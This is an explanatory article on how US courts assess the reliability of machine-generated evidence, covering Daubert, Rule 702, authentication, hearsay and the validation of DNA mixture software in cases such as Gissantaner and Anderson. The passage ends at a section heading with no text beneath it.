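# What courtroom reliability standards demand of AI outputs and their audit trails

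## The legal tests that a machine's output must pass

Machine-generated evidence is the output of a device or computer program that a party offers in court to prove a fact. It ranges from the reading on a scale to the answer of an AI system. United States courts have no single test for it. Judges apply rules written mostly with human witnesses and paper documents in mind, and which one applies depends on what the output is, who presents it and at what stage of a case it comes up.

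Over the past two decades, the arguments have centred on three technologies. A breath-alcohol machine uses software to calculate the alcohol in a driver's breath, usually from the infrared light the breath absorbs, and prosecutors use the resulting number to prove that the driver was over the legal limit. DNA mixture software, called probabilistic genotyping in the field, uses statistical models to calculate how strongly a sample containing several people's DNA supports the claim that a particular person contributed to it. It produces a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. A risk score is a number or category estimating how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court, based on recorded traits such as age and past arrests. Judges see it mostly when deciding on bail or a sentence.

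Disputes about these outputs are largely about records and tests. Source code is the human-readable instructions from which programmers build a program. Verification means checking that the software follows its written specification, while validation means testing whether the system gives correct enough results for its intended use, within stated limits. A program can match its specification and still give wrong answers if the specification is wrong. As it runs, the system records its inputs, settings, steps and outputs in a log. The audit trail includes the logs and any other records, such as calibration certificates and notes of who handled a sample, that let an outsider reconstruct how a particular output was produced.

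Lawyers call the party offering a piece of evidence its proponent and the other side the opponent. The judge decides admissibility, which is whether the jury may see the evidence. If the judge admits it, the jury decides how much weight to give it. It matters a great deal whether the judge or the jury assesses a given flaw in a machine.

### General acceptance and the Daubert factors

The older test comes from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The defendant wanted to use an early lie detector that relied on blood pressure. The court refused to allow it because a scientific technique had to have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". Several states, including New York, California and Illinois, still use the *Frye* test or a close variant.

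Frye is simple to apply because a judge who knows no statistics can still find out what specialists think. With software, though, it is hard to choose the specialists. Forensic geneticists may accept a DNA program that software engineers, who have never seen its code, would not vouch for, and the ruling can then depend on which group's acceptance counts.

The Supreme Court replaced Frye in the federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a suit over whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects. Daubert made the trial judge a gatekeeper who examines the method itself. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the body that drafts changes to the federal rules, later summarised the decision's five factors in an official note, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023):

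- whether anyone can test the technique or theory, or has done so;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential rate of error;
- whether standards and controls exist for its use, and whether people maintain them;
- whether the scientific community generally accepts it.

General acceptance survives as one factor among several. The Court's list is not exhaustive, and no factor on it is decisive. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended judges' gatekeeping duty to cover technical and other specialised experts as well as scientists, so an engineer who testifies about a program faces the same scrutiny as a chemist. Few judges are trained for this gatekeeping. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and education agency, gives them a reference manual on scientific evidence, and the manual's fourth edition has new guides on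 computer science and artificial intelligence.

### Rule 702 and the proponent's burden

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the federal test. A qualified expert may testify if the proponent shows the judge that, more likely than not:

- (a) the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury (or the judge, in a trial without one) to understand the evidence or decide a fact;
- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
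- (c) it comes from reliable principles and methods; and
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the case.

For a machine's output, (b) largely concerns what went into the program, (c) whether the program works in general, and (d) whether it worked and people used it properly in this case. Suppose a laboratory has good published tests of its DNA software on mixtures from two and three people. Those tests help with (c), but they do little for (d) if the sample in the case came from five people. The committee's note is strict here, quoting an appeals court's view that "any step that renders the analysis unreliable" makes the testimony inadmissible, whether the step distorts a sound method or merely misapplies it.

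An amendment that took effect on December 1, 2023 added the words "more likely than not" to Federal Rule of Evidence 702. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (Capra, 2024) describes the change from the perspective of the committee's reporter, the law professor who has prepared its drafts since 1996. Proponents of expert testimony had carried this burden since at least 2000, but it appeared only in a footnote to *Daubert* and a brief passage in a long committee note. Many courts overlooked it and held that a thin factual basis or a misapplied method affected the weight of the testimony rather than its admissibility, so they left the matter to the jury.

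Courts made that mistake by confusing two standards of proof, both in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025). Rule 104(a) covers admissibility in general, and Supreme Court precedent requires the judge to find the necessary facts more likely than not. Rule 104(b) covers evidence whose relevance depends on some further fact, and the proponent need only offer enough for a jury to find that fact. Courts had been screening experts by the easier standard of Rule 104(b), and in the 2023 note the committee called their rulings "an incorrect application of Rules 702 and 104(a)".

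Rule 104(a) still does not state its own standard. In May 2026 the committee recommended seeking public comment on a sentence that would state it, as the committee's chair, the federal judge Jesse Furman, reported to the parent committee (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Under the existing text, the evidence rules, except those on privilege, do not bind a judge who is deciding admissibility, so the judge may consider a validation study or a developer's affidavit that the jury could never see.

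The burden is moderate. A proponent has to show that the method is reliable, which is less than showing that its answer is correct, so two experts who reach opposite conclusions by accepted methods can both testify. Once the judge is satisfied, any remaining criticisms affect how much weight the evidence receives. An expert with a sufficient basis who has missed a few studies, for example, will face questions about them on cross-examination. The committee observed in 2000 that exclusion had been the exception since Daubert. If nobody objects, the judge doesn't have to make any finding of reliability, so much depends on the opponent's lawyer raising the issue. For most of this century, English courts have started by presuming that a computer was working properly.

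The 2023 amendment also changed item (d), which had required that the expert "has reliably applied" the method. It now requires that the opinion reflect a reliable application, so a judge can exclude a conclusion that goes further than the method supports. The committee had forensic witnesses in mind. Capra had given it a digest of cases suggesting that forensic experts overstated their conclusions in about a quarter of reported federal criminal cases. In its note, the committee now advises judges to get an estimate of the method's error rate where possible, and advises forensic experts not to claim total certainty when a method is subjective.

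The committee rejected a stricter early draft by Capra, which would have required a forensic method to be "repeatable, reproducible, and accurate for its intended use", as shown by empirical studies under suitable conditions. Members rejected it because it overlapped with Rule 702, left "forensic" undefined and singled out one group of experts. Federal law therefore has no express requirement that a forensic result be reproducible. A party who wants to challenge a result because a repeat run failed to reproduce it must rely on the general language of Rule 702(c) and (d).

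### Authentication is a lower bar

A proponent must also authenticate an item by showing that it is what the proponent says it is. Rule 901(a) requires only enough evidence that a jury could find this. For a breath test, an officer can testify that the slip came out of the machine after the driver blew into it. That testimony authenticates the slip but does not show that the number on it is right.

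Rule 901(b)(9) blurs the distinction between identity and reliability. It lets a proponent authenticate an item by describing a process or system and showing that it "produces an accurate result", which sounds much more like a test of reliability than of identity. Rule 902(13), in force since December 2017, lets the proponent make the same showing through a written certificate from a qualified person. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016), an article in *Judicature*, illustrates this with a lawsuit over whether someone plugged a USB drive into a computer. Windows automatically logs each connection. A forensic technician certifies that the system regularly records such events, that the recording process is accurate and that the printout matches the log. The proponent gives the other side written notice and makes the certificate and printout available for inspection.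 If the other side does not dispute the process, the technician does not have to testify in court.

The litigator Gregory Joseph explains in *Self Authentication of Electronic Evidence* that the certificate must set out the certifier's qualifications, the testimony the certifier would give in person and the process that produced the record. A companion provision, Rule 902(14), covers copies of data in the same way. To verify a copy, a technician typically compares hash values, which are short strings computed from a file's contents that will almost certainly differ if anyone has altered the copy.

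Authentication does not establish reliability. When the committee adopted Rule 902(13), it wrote that a certificate "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable". Matching hash values show that a copy of a log is faithful, but not that the information the program logged is correct.

Courts do mix up the two questions, and an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, gives some evidence of how often the problem arises. It reports a search of Westlaw and Lexis for "901(b)(9)" in federal opinions from January 1, 2020 to April 1, 2026. Nineteen opinions fit the study. Twelve were civil and seven criminal; sixteen came from trial courts and three from appeals courts. The evidence was admissible, or potentially so, in twelve of the nineteen. The proponent had relied on Rule 901(b)(9) in only two. The court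 named the rule as a suitable method in ten, and the opponent raised it in eight, often to complain that the proponent had not used it (the groups overlap slightly). Thirteen opinions also mentioned the simpler alternative of calling a witness with knowledge of the item.

Almost all of the disputes concerned data from phones, computers, GPS units and similar electronics. Only one involved AI, a New York prosecution in which software had allegedly decrypted and organised a set of messages. Nineteen opinions in six years is a small sample, and it leans toward contested evidence because judges seldom write opinions about admitting undisputed printouts. It therefore cannot show how often lawyers use the rule.

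In the New York case, the judge declined to admit the message spreadsheets wholesale because the government's certificate did nothing to establish the "origins or reliability" of the information. A Mississippi federal court held that tracking data from a UPS truck was not self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. Both courts demanded proof of accuracy at a stage where the proponent should have needed only to show what the item was. The Eighth Circuit did not require such proof for an Apple AirTag that a woman had used to trace missing mail. It accepted her testimony although she was "not familiar with the internal operations of the device".

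The AirTag ruling seems sensible for a familiar gadget, but output from much less familiar ones can be admitted the same way. Rule 702 plainly applies when an expert relies on an AI system to form an opinion. Furman pointed out that it does not clearly apply when the output is admitted under a Rule 902(13) certificate, or through a lay witness who ran a facial recognition program without knowing how it works. The committee has drafted a new Rule 707 to close that gap but has not adopted it.

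### Why hearsay and confrontation rules fit machines badly

The law's main safeguard for human accounts given outside court is the rule against hearsay. A party generally may not use an absent person's statement to prove that what it asserts is true, because the other side cannot cross-examine that person. Rule 801 defines a "statement" as a person's assertion, so a machine's output is not hearsay.

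The Ninth Circuit applied this reasoning in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), where the defendant said that he had been on the Mexican side of the border when agents arrested him. Prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth image with a marker at the coordinates of the arrest. The court held that a marker placed by the program was not a person's statement, so the hearsay rules did not apply. It treated possible malfunction as an authentication issue and said that a proponent facing that objection would have to establish Google Earth's "reliability and accuracy". The question of accuracy therefore falls under Rule 901(b)(9), where the standard of proof is low.

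The committee reasoned that machine output should not be treated as hearsay because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and a program cannot be cross-examined. But taking the output out of the hearsay rules also removes some protections. Rule 806, for instance, lets a party attack an absent speaker's credibility with that person's inconsistent statements. The rule's text does not cover a machine that gave two different answers to the same question, so the opponent has to present those answers to the jury some other way, usually through an expert.

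Audit trails often contain both machine data, such as the time a server logged a connection, and people's statements, such as a technician's typed comment that the instrument "seemed fine". The statements need a hearsay exception, usually Rule 803(6), which covers records that an organisation makes at or near the time of the event as a regular practice. The exception fails if the opponent shows that the source or the way of preparing the record was untrustworthy. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), the Third Circuit split Facebook's records along these lines. Account names, dates and times could qualify as business records, but the content of the chats could not, because Facebook neither checked it nor relied on it.

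In criminal cases the Sixth Amendment adds a right to confront the witnesses against the accused. Since *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), a prosecutor cannot substitute a laboratory analyst's affidavit for the analyst's testimony. Courts have not extended this rule to instruments. In *United States v. Moon* (2008), which involved readings from a spectrometer and a gas chromatograph, the Seventh Circuit wrote: "Nor is a machine a 'witness against' anyone." In the *Judicature* article's example of a heroin test, the chromatograph's printed result can be admitted with a certificate, but the chemist's written opinion that the sample contained heroin can be admitted only if the chemist testifies.

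The line is workable for a chromatograph, where the chemist does most of the interpreting. It protects the defendant less as software takes over that work, because nobody has to defend the program's judgements under oath. The defendant can confront only the people who prepared the sample, chose the settings and decided that the run was good. The law on confronting them is also changing. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) the Supreme Court held that a substitute expert may not pass on an absent analyst's testimonial statements to the jury as the basis for an opinion. Lower courts disagree about whether the expert may still rely on those statements without mentioning them, and Furman reported that most appear to think not.

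### What the defence can find out

An opponent who cannot question the program needs documents instead. In federal criminal cases, the rules on discovery, the exchange of information before trial, entitle a defendant to request data and test reports held by the government that are material to the defence, along with the opinions of the government's experts and their reasons. *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) also requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused and is material to guilt or punishment. Later decisions extended this duty to material that undermines a prosecution witness and to evidence known to the police. The duty could well cover a service record showing that a breath machine gave false readings in the week of the arrest. Civil litigants can generally request anything relevant that is proportionate to the needs of the case.

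These duties bind the government, but a private company often holds the most useful material. A police laboratory may be licensed to run a program without having seen its source code, its list of known bugs or the developer's internal tests. The defendant can ask the court for a subpoena to the company. Federal courts expect the request to be specific and to seek relevant, admissible evidence, which is hard for a defendant looking for an error in code that only the company has read.

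The company may also claim trade-secret privilege, a right to withhold valuable business information that it has kept secret. The federal rules do not expressly include this privilege and leave the subject to judge-made law. Some states have statutes, such as California's, which protects the owner of a trade secret unless the privilege would conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. The privilege is therefore qualified, and judges ordinarily weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the other side's need for the material.

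Courts often issue a protective order, which lets the other side inspect confidential material but forbids wider disclosure. The order might allow only named experts to read the code, on an isolated computer and without copying it. Companies object that a single leak could give a competitor years of their work. Defence lawyers answer that courts routinely manage the same risk in patent suits between rivals, who have a far stronger incentive to misuse the code. The defence lawyers' argument seems stronger on whether to allow access at all. The terms of access are harder to settle, because many faults show up only when a program runs, and an expert who may only read the code cannot run it.

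### Sentencing, bail and other proceedings outside the rules

None of these tests apply to sentencing, bail decisions, granting or revoking probation, grand juries, or the issuing of arrest and search warrants, because Rule 1101 exempts those proceedings from the evidence rules. A facial recognition match can help justify an arrest without any judge having considered its error rate. Risk scores are the clearest case because courts mainly use them in bail and sentencing, where a federal judge may read one without asking whether it would pass Rule 702.

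Some limits on unreliable information still apply at sentencing. Defendants have a due process right not to be sentenced on materially false information, and the federal sentencing guidelines call for "sufficient indicia of reliability", a looser standard than Rule 702's, with no list of factors. But while Rule 1101 exempts sentencing from most of the rules of evidence, it keeps the rules on privilege in force at every stage of a case. The developer of a risk score can therefore invoke whatever trade-secret privilege the courts recognise in a hearing where nobody has to prove that the score is reliable.

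## How DNA mixture software is tested on known samples

Rule 702 applies at trial, where prosecutors defend DNA mixture software mainly with tests on known samples. For example, a laboratory might mix DNA from three volunteers, run the program on the mixture, and check whether the result points to those three people and away from everyone else. How much such a test can prove depends on how the program calculates its result.

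### From peaks to a likelihood ratio

Forensic laboratories compare people's DNA at a set of places on the genome called markers, often about 15 to 20. At each marker a short piece of DNA repeats, and the number of repeats varies between people. A version with a given number of repeats is called an allele. Everyone inherits one allele per marker from each parent, and the pair is their genotype at that marker. Someone with the genotype 7,14 has one copy with seven repeats and one with fourteen. The laboratory copies the DNA in a sample many times, sorts the copies by length and plots them as a row of peaks. A peak's position identifies the allele, and its height roughly reflects how much of that allele the sample contained.

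One person's DNA gives one or two peaks at a marker. A mixture usually gives more, and someone has to work out which peaks come from the same person. Small samples make this harder. When a contributor left only a few cells, copying may miss one of that person's alleles, which is called drop-out. A stray DNA fragment can add a peak that belongs to no contributor. Copying also produces small by-product peaks, usually one repeat shorter than a true allele, which look much like the alleles of someone who left very little DNA.

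Analysts used to set a height threshold, count every peak above it as present and ignore the rest. Two programs dominate the American case law on the newer approach: STRmix, which comes from a New Zealand government institute, and TrueAllele, from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics. Both use the heights themselves. Broadly, they work like this:

1. The analyst chooses which data to enter and how many people to assume contributed.
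2. The program proposes a genotype for each contributor, along with how much DNA each one left and how far it has degraded.
3. It calculates what peaks this proposal would produce, allowing for missing alleles and by-products, and how probable the observed peaks would then be.
4. It changes the proposal at random and compares the fit. It keeps changes that fit better and sometimes keeps ones that fit worse, so that it does not get stuck on an early guess.
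5. After many thousands of rounds, the share of rounds spent on each combination of genotypes becomes that combination's weight.
6. It compares the weighted genotypes with the suspect's and calculates a likelihood ratio.

The random search in steps 2 to 5 is called Markov chain Monte Carlo.

*TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* (Perlin, Dormer and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from a single marker. The mixture had two tall peaks, at alleles 7 and 14, and two about half as high, at 10 and 12. Probably one person with genotype 7,14 left twice as much DNA as another with genotype 10,12. TrueAllele gave 10,12 a weight of 98% for the minor contributor. About 2.7% of the population has that genotype, so the likelihood ratio for a suspect who has it is 98% divided by 2.7%, or about 37. The threshold method uses only the presence of the four alleles, which leaves ten possible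 pairs, and it gave a ratio of 4 for the same suspect.

In symbols, LR = P(E|Hp) / P(E|Hd). E is the set of observed peaks. Hp is the prosecution's hypothesis (for example, that the suspect and two unknown people contributed), and Hd is the defence's (that three unknown people did). To get each probability for a mixture, the program adds up all the genotype combinations the hypothesis allows, weighting each by how common it is and how well it explains the peaks.

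With a clean sample from one person, the sum has only one term. Suppose the sample shows two alleles with population frequencies of 0.1 and 0.2. If the suspect has both and is the source, the laboratory should see exactly these peaks, so the numerator is 1. The denominator is the probability that a random person has both alleles, which is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04 (the 2 is because either allele can come from either parent). The likelihood ratio is 1/0.04 = 25. Ten independent markers like this one give a combined ratio of 25^10, or about 9.5 × 10^13.

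That figure compares the suspect with an unrelated stranger. A full sibling of the true source would have the same pair at a given marker about a third of the time, so if the rival hypothesis is a sibling, the same peaks give a ratio of only about 3 per marker and about 56,000 over all ten.

### How high a non-contributor can score

People who left no DNA in a mixture will sometimes fit it by chance. If the program's model is right, the probability that a non-contributor gets a likelihood ratio of x or more is at most 1/x. For example, no more than one non-contributor in a million should get a ratio of a million or more.

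The proof is short. Suppose Hd is true, and average the likelihood ratio over every result the laboratory could have obtained, weighting each by its probability:

Σ P(E|Hd) × P(E|Hp) / P(E|Hd) = Σ P(E|Hp) ≤ 1

The P(E|Hd) terms cancel, leaving a sum of probabilities that cannot exceed 1, so non-contributors have an average likelihood ratio of at most 1. At most one in a thousand of them can score 1,000 or higher, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 1. In the single-marker example the bound is exact, since one unrelated person in 25 has the genotype and scores 25.

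The cancellation works only if the program's P(E|Hd) matches how real samples behave. It fails if the analyst assumes the wrong number of contributors, if the model's estimate of how often alleles go missing is wrong, or if the true source was the suspect's brother and Hd covered only unrelated people. Analysts can't detect these mistakes from the ratio alone, even if it is in the trillions, so laboratories need to run the program on samples whose makeup they know.

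Direct testing becomes impractical for large likelihood ratios. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes a point from a 2024 article on comparing programs: checking a ratio of a billion takes more than a billion comparisons with non-contributors, or else a statistical shortcut. Courts regularly hear much larger ratios, and confidence in them rests on the model having performed well at lower values.

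### What the validation studies found

In *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems using the PROVEDIt dataset* (2021), Riman, Iyer and Vallone of NIST tested STRmix and the open-source program EuroForMix. They used a public set of laboratory mixtures, so others can repeat the test. The set had 154 mixtures of two people, 147 of three and 127 of four, made from the DNA of 22 people. Some samples were damaged or very small. Riman and colleagues compared each mixture with all of its true contributors and with an equal number of non-contributors, whose profiles came from real people in a US population sample, for a total of 1,257 comparisons of each kind.

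STRmix gave 26 true contributors a likelihood ratio below 1, which favours exclusion, and 17 non-contributors a ratio above 1. Fourteen of the 17 false inclusions came from four-person mixtures. EuroForMix missed only 6 true contributors but falsely included 209 people, 162 of them in four-person mixtures. Nearly all of these false inclusions were weak. The highest ratio for a non-contributor was 587 with STRmix and 167 with EuroForMix. In theory, the chance that a non-contributor gets a ratio of x or more is at most 1/x, so at most about two ratios of 587 or more would be expected in 1,257 tries. A ratio of 587 is modest evidence. If 10,000 people had been equally likely to leave the DNA, it would raise one person's probability of having done so from 0.01% to about 5.5%.

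STRmix gave two of the people it missed a ratio of exactly 0, because a single marker ruled them out although almost all the others favoured inclusion. Riman and colleagues reran those two with a longer random search, and both ratios rose above 10^19. They could spot the mistake because they knew who was in the mixture. They also gave the programs the true number of contributors, which a casework analyst has to estimate, so their error rates are probably a best case in that respect.

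Perlin and colleagues ran TrueAllele on 92 evidence items from 72 criminal cases, mostly mixtures of two or three people, and reported 101 matches. Mark Perlin founded Cybergenetics, and his co-authors came from the company and from Virginia's state forensic laboratory. To look for false inclusions, they generated 10,000 random genotypes for each of three population groups and compared them all with the 101 matching evidence genotypes, making 3.03 million comparisons. The likelihood ratio exceeded 1 in 133 of these comparisons and exceeded 1,000 in only one.

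| Program and samples | Contributors | Non-contributor comparisons | Ratio above 1 | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRmix, 428 laboratory mixtures | 2 to 4 | 1,257 | 17 (1.4%) | NIST |
| EuroForMix, same mixtures | 2 to 4 | 1,257 | 209 (16.6%) | NIST |
| TrueAllele, 101 genotypes from 72 cases | 2 to 4 | 3,030,000 | 133 (0.004%) | Cybergenetics and Virginia's laboratory |

The two programs were tested on different samples, so these rates do not show that TrueAllele is hundreds of times better than STRmix. The TrueAllele figure also covers only evidence genotypes that had already produced a match with someone, and leaves out ten comparisons that had not. The non-contributors in the TrueAllele test were simulated from the same kind of allele frequencies that the program uses, so the test could not reveal an error in those frequencies. The evidence came from real crime scenes, where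 nobody knows for certain who left DNA, so the study could not directly measure how often TrueAllele missed a true contributor.

In *United States v. Gissantaner* (Sutton, 2021), a federal appeals judge described another STRmix study, which was peer-reviewed and involved 300,000 people known not to be in a mixture. STRmix excluded them 99.1% of the time, and most of its false inclusions came with low likelihood ratios. The judge also cited the FBI's own tests and a compilation of internal tests from 31 laboratories. In an internal test, or internal validation, a laboratory tests its own copy of the software with its own equipment, separately from the developer's tests.

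### The PCAST limits and the NIST review

In its 2016 report *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists who advised the White House, accepted that the published evidence supported some programs for mixtures of three people. This applied only if the minor contributor supplied at least 20% of the intact DNA and the sample held more than the minimum amount the method needed. The council wanted several groups with no connection to the developers to do further testing outside those limits.

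Butler and colleagues published a draft of the NIST review in June 2021 and the final version in December 2024. They aimed to judge from public data how reliable mixture interpretation is. After reading 63 sets of comments, they concluded that no overall judgment was possible for casework, largely because a mixture has no true likelihood ratio to compare with the program's result. A known sample shows whether the ratio should be above or below 1, but not whether it should be ten thousand or ten million. Different programs and different analysts can produce quite different ratios for the same mixture.

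Butler and colleagues still call probabilistic genotyping the best tool available, but they want its use in any case to rest on tests of known samples "similar in complexity" to the one in that case. They found that public validation data lacked the detail an outsider would need to assess reliability. Several laboratories offered to show them unpublished validation studies in private, but the team declined, reasoning that the public would then have to trust NIST instead of the laboratory. They also found that most proficiency tests, which check analysts' own skill, used single-person samples or simple two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA.

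PCAST's 20% threshold is easier for a judge to apply, but it is based on the studies available in 2016. The NIST approach better reflects how difficult a sample is, but it depends on data that a defendant may be unable to get.

### Gissantaner and the seven-percent contributor

The problem came to court after Michigan police found a pistol in Daniel Gissantaner's house, inside a chest that belonged to his roommate. Prosecutors charged Gissantaner with possessing a gun as a convicted felon. The state police laboratory concluded that three people's DNA was on the pistol, and STRmix estimated their shares at 68%, 25% and 7%. The smallest share, well below PCAST's 20% threshold, came to about 49 picograms, the DNA of eight or nine cells. STRmix calculated a likelihood ratio of 49 million for Gissantaner as its source.

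In *United States v. Daniel Gissantaner*, District Judge Neff excluded the result in 2019 after hearing from experts for both sides and two she had appointed. According to a Duke Law (2020) post about a brief that forensic-evidence scholars filed in the appeal, her main concern was that the laboratory had not validated the software for a sample this complex.

The Sixth Circuit reversed in March 2021. Writing for the court, Sutton held that Neff had misread three of the Daubert factors:

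- On testing, she had asked whether people other than the developer had tested STRmix adequately. The proper question was whether anyone could test it, and laboratory mixtures make that possible.
- On peer review, she had required independent authors. Publication after review by other scientists was normally enough, and more than 50 peer-reviewed articles had addressed STRmix, at least two of them by people unconnected with its development.
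- On general acceptance, she had given too much weight to criticism from computer scientists and to doubts about small samples. More than 45 of the roughly 200 US forensic laboratories used the program, including the FBI's.

On the fourth factor, error rates, he relied on the study of 300,000 non-contributors and on published guidelines for using such software.

Sutton then considered whether the laboratory had applied the method reliably. Its internal validation had included a mixture with a 4% contributor and another with 26 picograms from the minor contributor. Supplementary data added a laboratory mixture (3.2%, 32 picograms) and a sample from an old case (4%, 10 picograms). Neff had objected that the laboratory's summary did not mention such samples and that the supplement gave neither their likelihood ratios nor their false-positive rates. Sutton considered these gaps in presentation.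 The government had offered more data, and Neff had turned it down. Sutton left the remaining doubts to cross-examination.

He also found it odd that Neff trusted STRmix's estimate of 7% for the minor contributor's share and then distrusted the program because the share was 7%. But the shares come from the overall pattern of peak heights, so a program might estimate them well and still be poor at working out which alleles the smallest contributor had.

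The ruling on testability is hard to fault as a reading of precedent, but the standard is very easy to meet, because even a program that had failed every test would be testable. In practice, courts have to screen out unreliable software by considering its error rate and whether it was reliably applied in the case. Sutton decided *Gissantaner* before the 2023 amendment to Rule 702 spelled out the proponent's burden on both.

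### Anderson and the five factors

The fullest recent treatment is a March 26, 2026 decision by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Pennsylvania police had taken a gun from a bag that also held Hunter Anderson's identification. The state laboratory found DNA from several people on the gun but could not determine whether any of it was Anderson's. Police sent the data to Cybergenetics, where TrueAllele calculated a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. In *United States v. Anderson*, the trial judge, Brann (2023), admitted the evidence after a two-day hearing. Anderson pleaded guilty but kept his right to appeal that ruling, so no jury considered the likelihood ratio. In *United States v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Bove (2026) affirmed the ruling for a three-judge panel, taking the Daubert factors one at a time.

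TrueAllele met the testability requirement because anyone can make mixtures in a laboratory and check whether the program gets them right. Anderson's lawyers had received its algorithm and could use a computer running the program, with the profiles from the case and about 27,000 others. The program had also been tested. The government pointed to 42 validation studies, and Cybergenetics had run the profiles in the case through five programs from other developers, all of which gave similar ratios. That comparison is good evidence against a serious fault specific to TrueAllele, but it could not detect a fault in what all six programs shared, such as a contaminated swab.

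As the error rate, Bove cited a false-positive rate of 0.005% from the Virginia study by Perlin, who was also the government's expert, and compared it with Perlin's estimate of 2% to 6% for human analysts. The opinion does not state what counted as a false positive. In the study, it was any likelihood ratio above 1, the lowest possible threshold, and the rate fell as the ratio rose. For a ratio as large as Anderson's, Perlin estimated an error rate of about one in 146 trillion. The Virginia study included only about three million comparisons, so this estimate extrapolates far beyond the data and depends on the accuracy of the model. The 0.005% rate was observed, but only in comparisons of random strangers with other people's mixtures.

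Anderson's lawyers argued that these rates ignored operator mistakes and coding faults. Analysts do choose the number of contributors, some settings and how many times to run the program. Bove replied that the court had already accepted fingerprint comparison, which leaves examiners more discretion. A defence expert had cited an industry average of six errors per thousand lines of code, but nobody had linked that average to an actual error in TrueAllele.

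Bove relied on guidelines published in 2015 by an FBI-sponsored working group and on a 2020 national standard for validating this kind of software. Cybergenetics had submitted a written account of how it complied. Anderson disputed parts of that account, and Bove left the dispute for cross-examination. He held that a failure to follow software-engineering standards was no ground for exclusion, but took no position on whether the developers should follow them.

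Eight of the 42 validation studies were peer-reviewed. Perlin co-wrote seven of those eight, and one of the eight tested mixtures of DNA from up to ten people.

Bove found that the field of forensic DNA identification generally accepted the program. Perlin had testified that it had been used by some 400 organisations over more than 25 years and by more than 250 defence teams, and that US courts had admitted its results in 37 cases. The defence experts said that computer scientists and software engineers did not accept it. Bove considered those the wrong fields, since nearly every science now uses software and he saw no obvious limit to the experts' argument. He acknowledged the NIST reviewers' complaint about missing public data, but wrote that further outside review had never been decisive under Daubert.

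Bove gave a narrow reason for refusing Anderson's main unmet request, which was for the source code. The testability factor concerns whether an opponent can check the method against objective results, and the defence could do that by running the program. The defence also had the algorithm, a log of changes and bug fixes, and access to the source code of the rival programs. The discovery rules determine whether fairness requires more disclosure, and Bove wrote that "Daubert is not a criminal discovery device". He noted that one of Anderson's experts had reviewed the code under a protective order in an earlier case, *United States v. Ellis*, and had not identified any fault from that review. The holding therefore does not establish that source code is irrelevant to reliability, or that a judge may never order its release.

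Running a program tests its answers better than reading its code does, but designing a validation study takes time, money and expert help that public defenders seldom have. The government is also supposed to bear the burden of proving reliability.

### Developers' own studies and unlike samples

Both appeals courts considered the complaint that the software's developers had also tested it. They answered that anonymous reviewers provide the independence. Sutton added that STRmix's principal developer is a civil servant whose agency receives the licence fees, and that companies produced many medical advances, including COVID-19 vaccines. The vaccine comparison is incomplete because US regulators examine the trial data before approving a vaccine, while journal reviewers usually read the paper and may never see the data behind it. Butler and colleagues found that articles in this field did not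 always include enough data for an independent check.

The complaint about developer authorship is now much weaker for STRmix. Riman and colleagues, who had no part in developing it, published the likelihood ratios they obtained and found a low rate of false inclusion, with no very high scores among the false inclusions. Their study did not cover TrueAllele. The case for TrueAllele depends more heavily on its developer, Perlin, who is an author of seven of its eight peer-reviewed studies, although the five-program comparison in *Anderson* gives some outside support. Authorship would matter much less if developers released their test data, as Butler and colleagues recommend.

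Good results on easy mixtures are weak evidence of accuracy on hard ones. In the NIST test, STRmix falsely included 0.3% of non-contributors in two-person mixtures and 2.8% in four-person mixtures. For EuroForMix, the figures were 2% and 32%. An average over all the samples hides this difference, and a laboratory can lower its average error rate by testing more easy samples.

The courts replied by pointing to tests on difficult samples, such as the 3.2% contributor in *Gissantaner* and the ten-person mixtures in *Anderson*. Sutton also explained that STRmix reports lower ratios when it has less DNA, so a poor sample should produce a weak result instead of a wrong one. The NIST data partly support this, because the highest ratio for a false inclusion was 587, while Gissantaner's ratio was 49 million.

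But a handful of similar samples cannot establish a low error rate. It takes about 300 tests without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 1%. The Michigan laboratory's figures showed that it had tested samples like Gissantaner's, but Neff could not tell how well it had done without the false-positive rates. The number of contributors is only one measure of a sample's difficulty. Bove observed that the ten-person mixtures were more complex than the one on Anderson's gun, yet his opinion does not state how many people contributed to that mixture or how much of the DNA was supposedly Anderson's. Without those facts, a reader cannot match the case to any of the 42 studies.

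Some trial judges have insisted on a closer fit between the samples tested and the evidence in the case. According to the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' page *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, a federal judge in New York excluded DNA evidence in 2025 partly because six biological relatives had used the comforter it came from. Relatives share many alleles, so a study that uses unrelated non-contributors provides little information about how the software handles relatives. The judge also cited gaps in the laboratory's capability and the government's failure to give the laboratory necessary facts. The government appealed.

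### Why a long record in court is not a test

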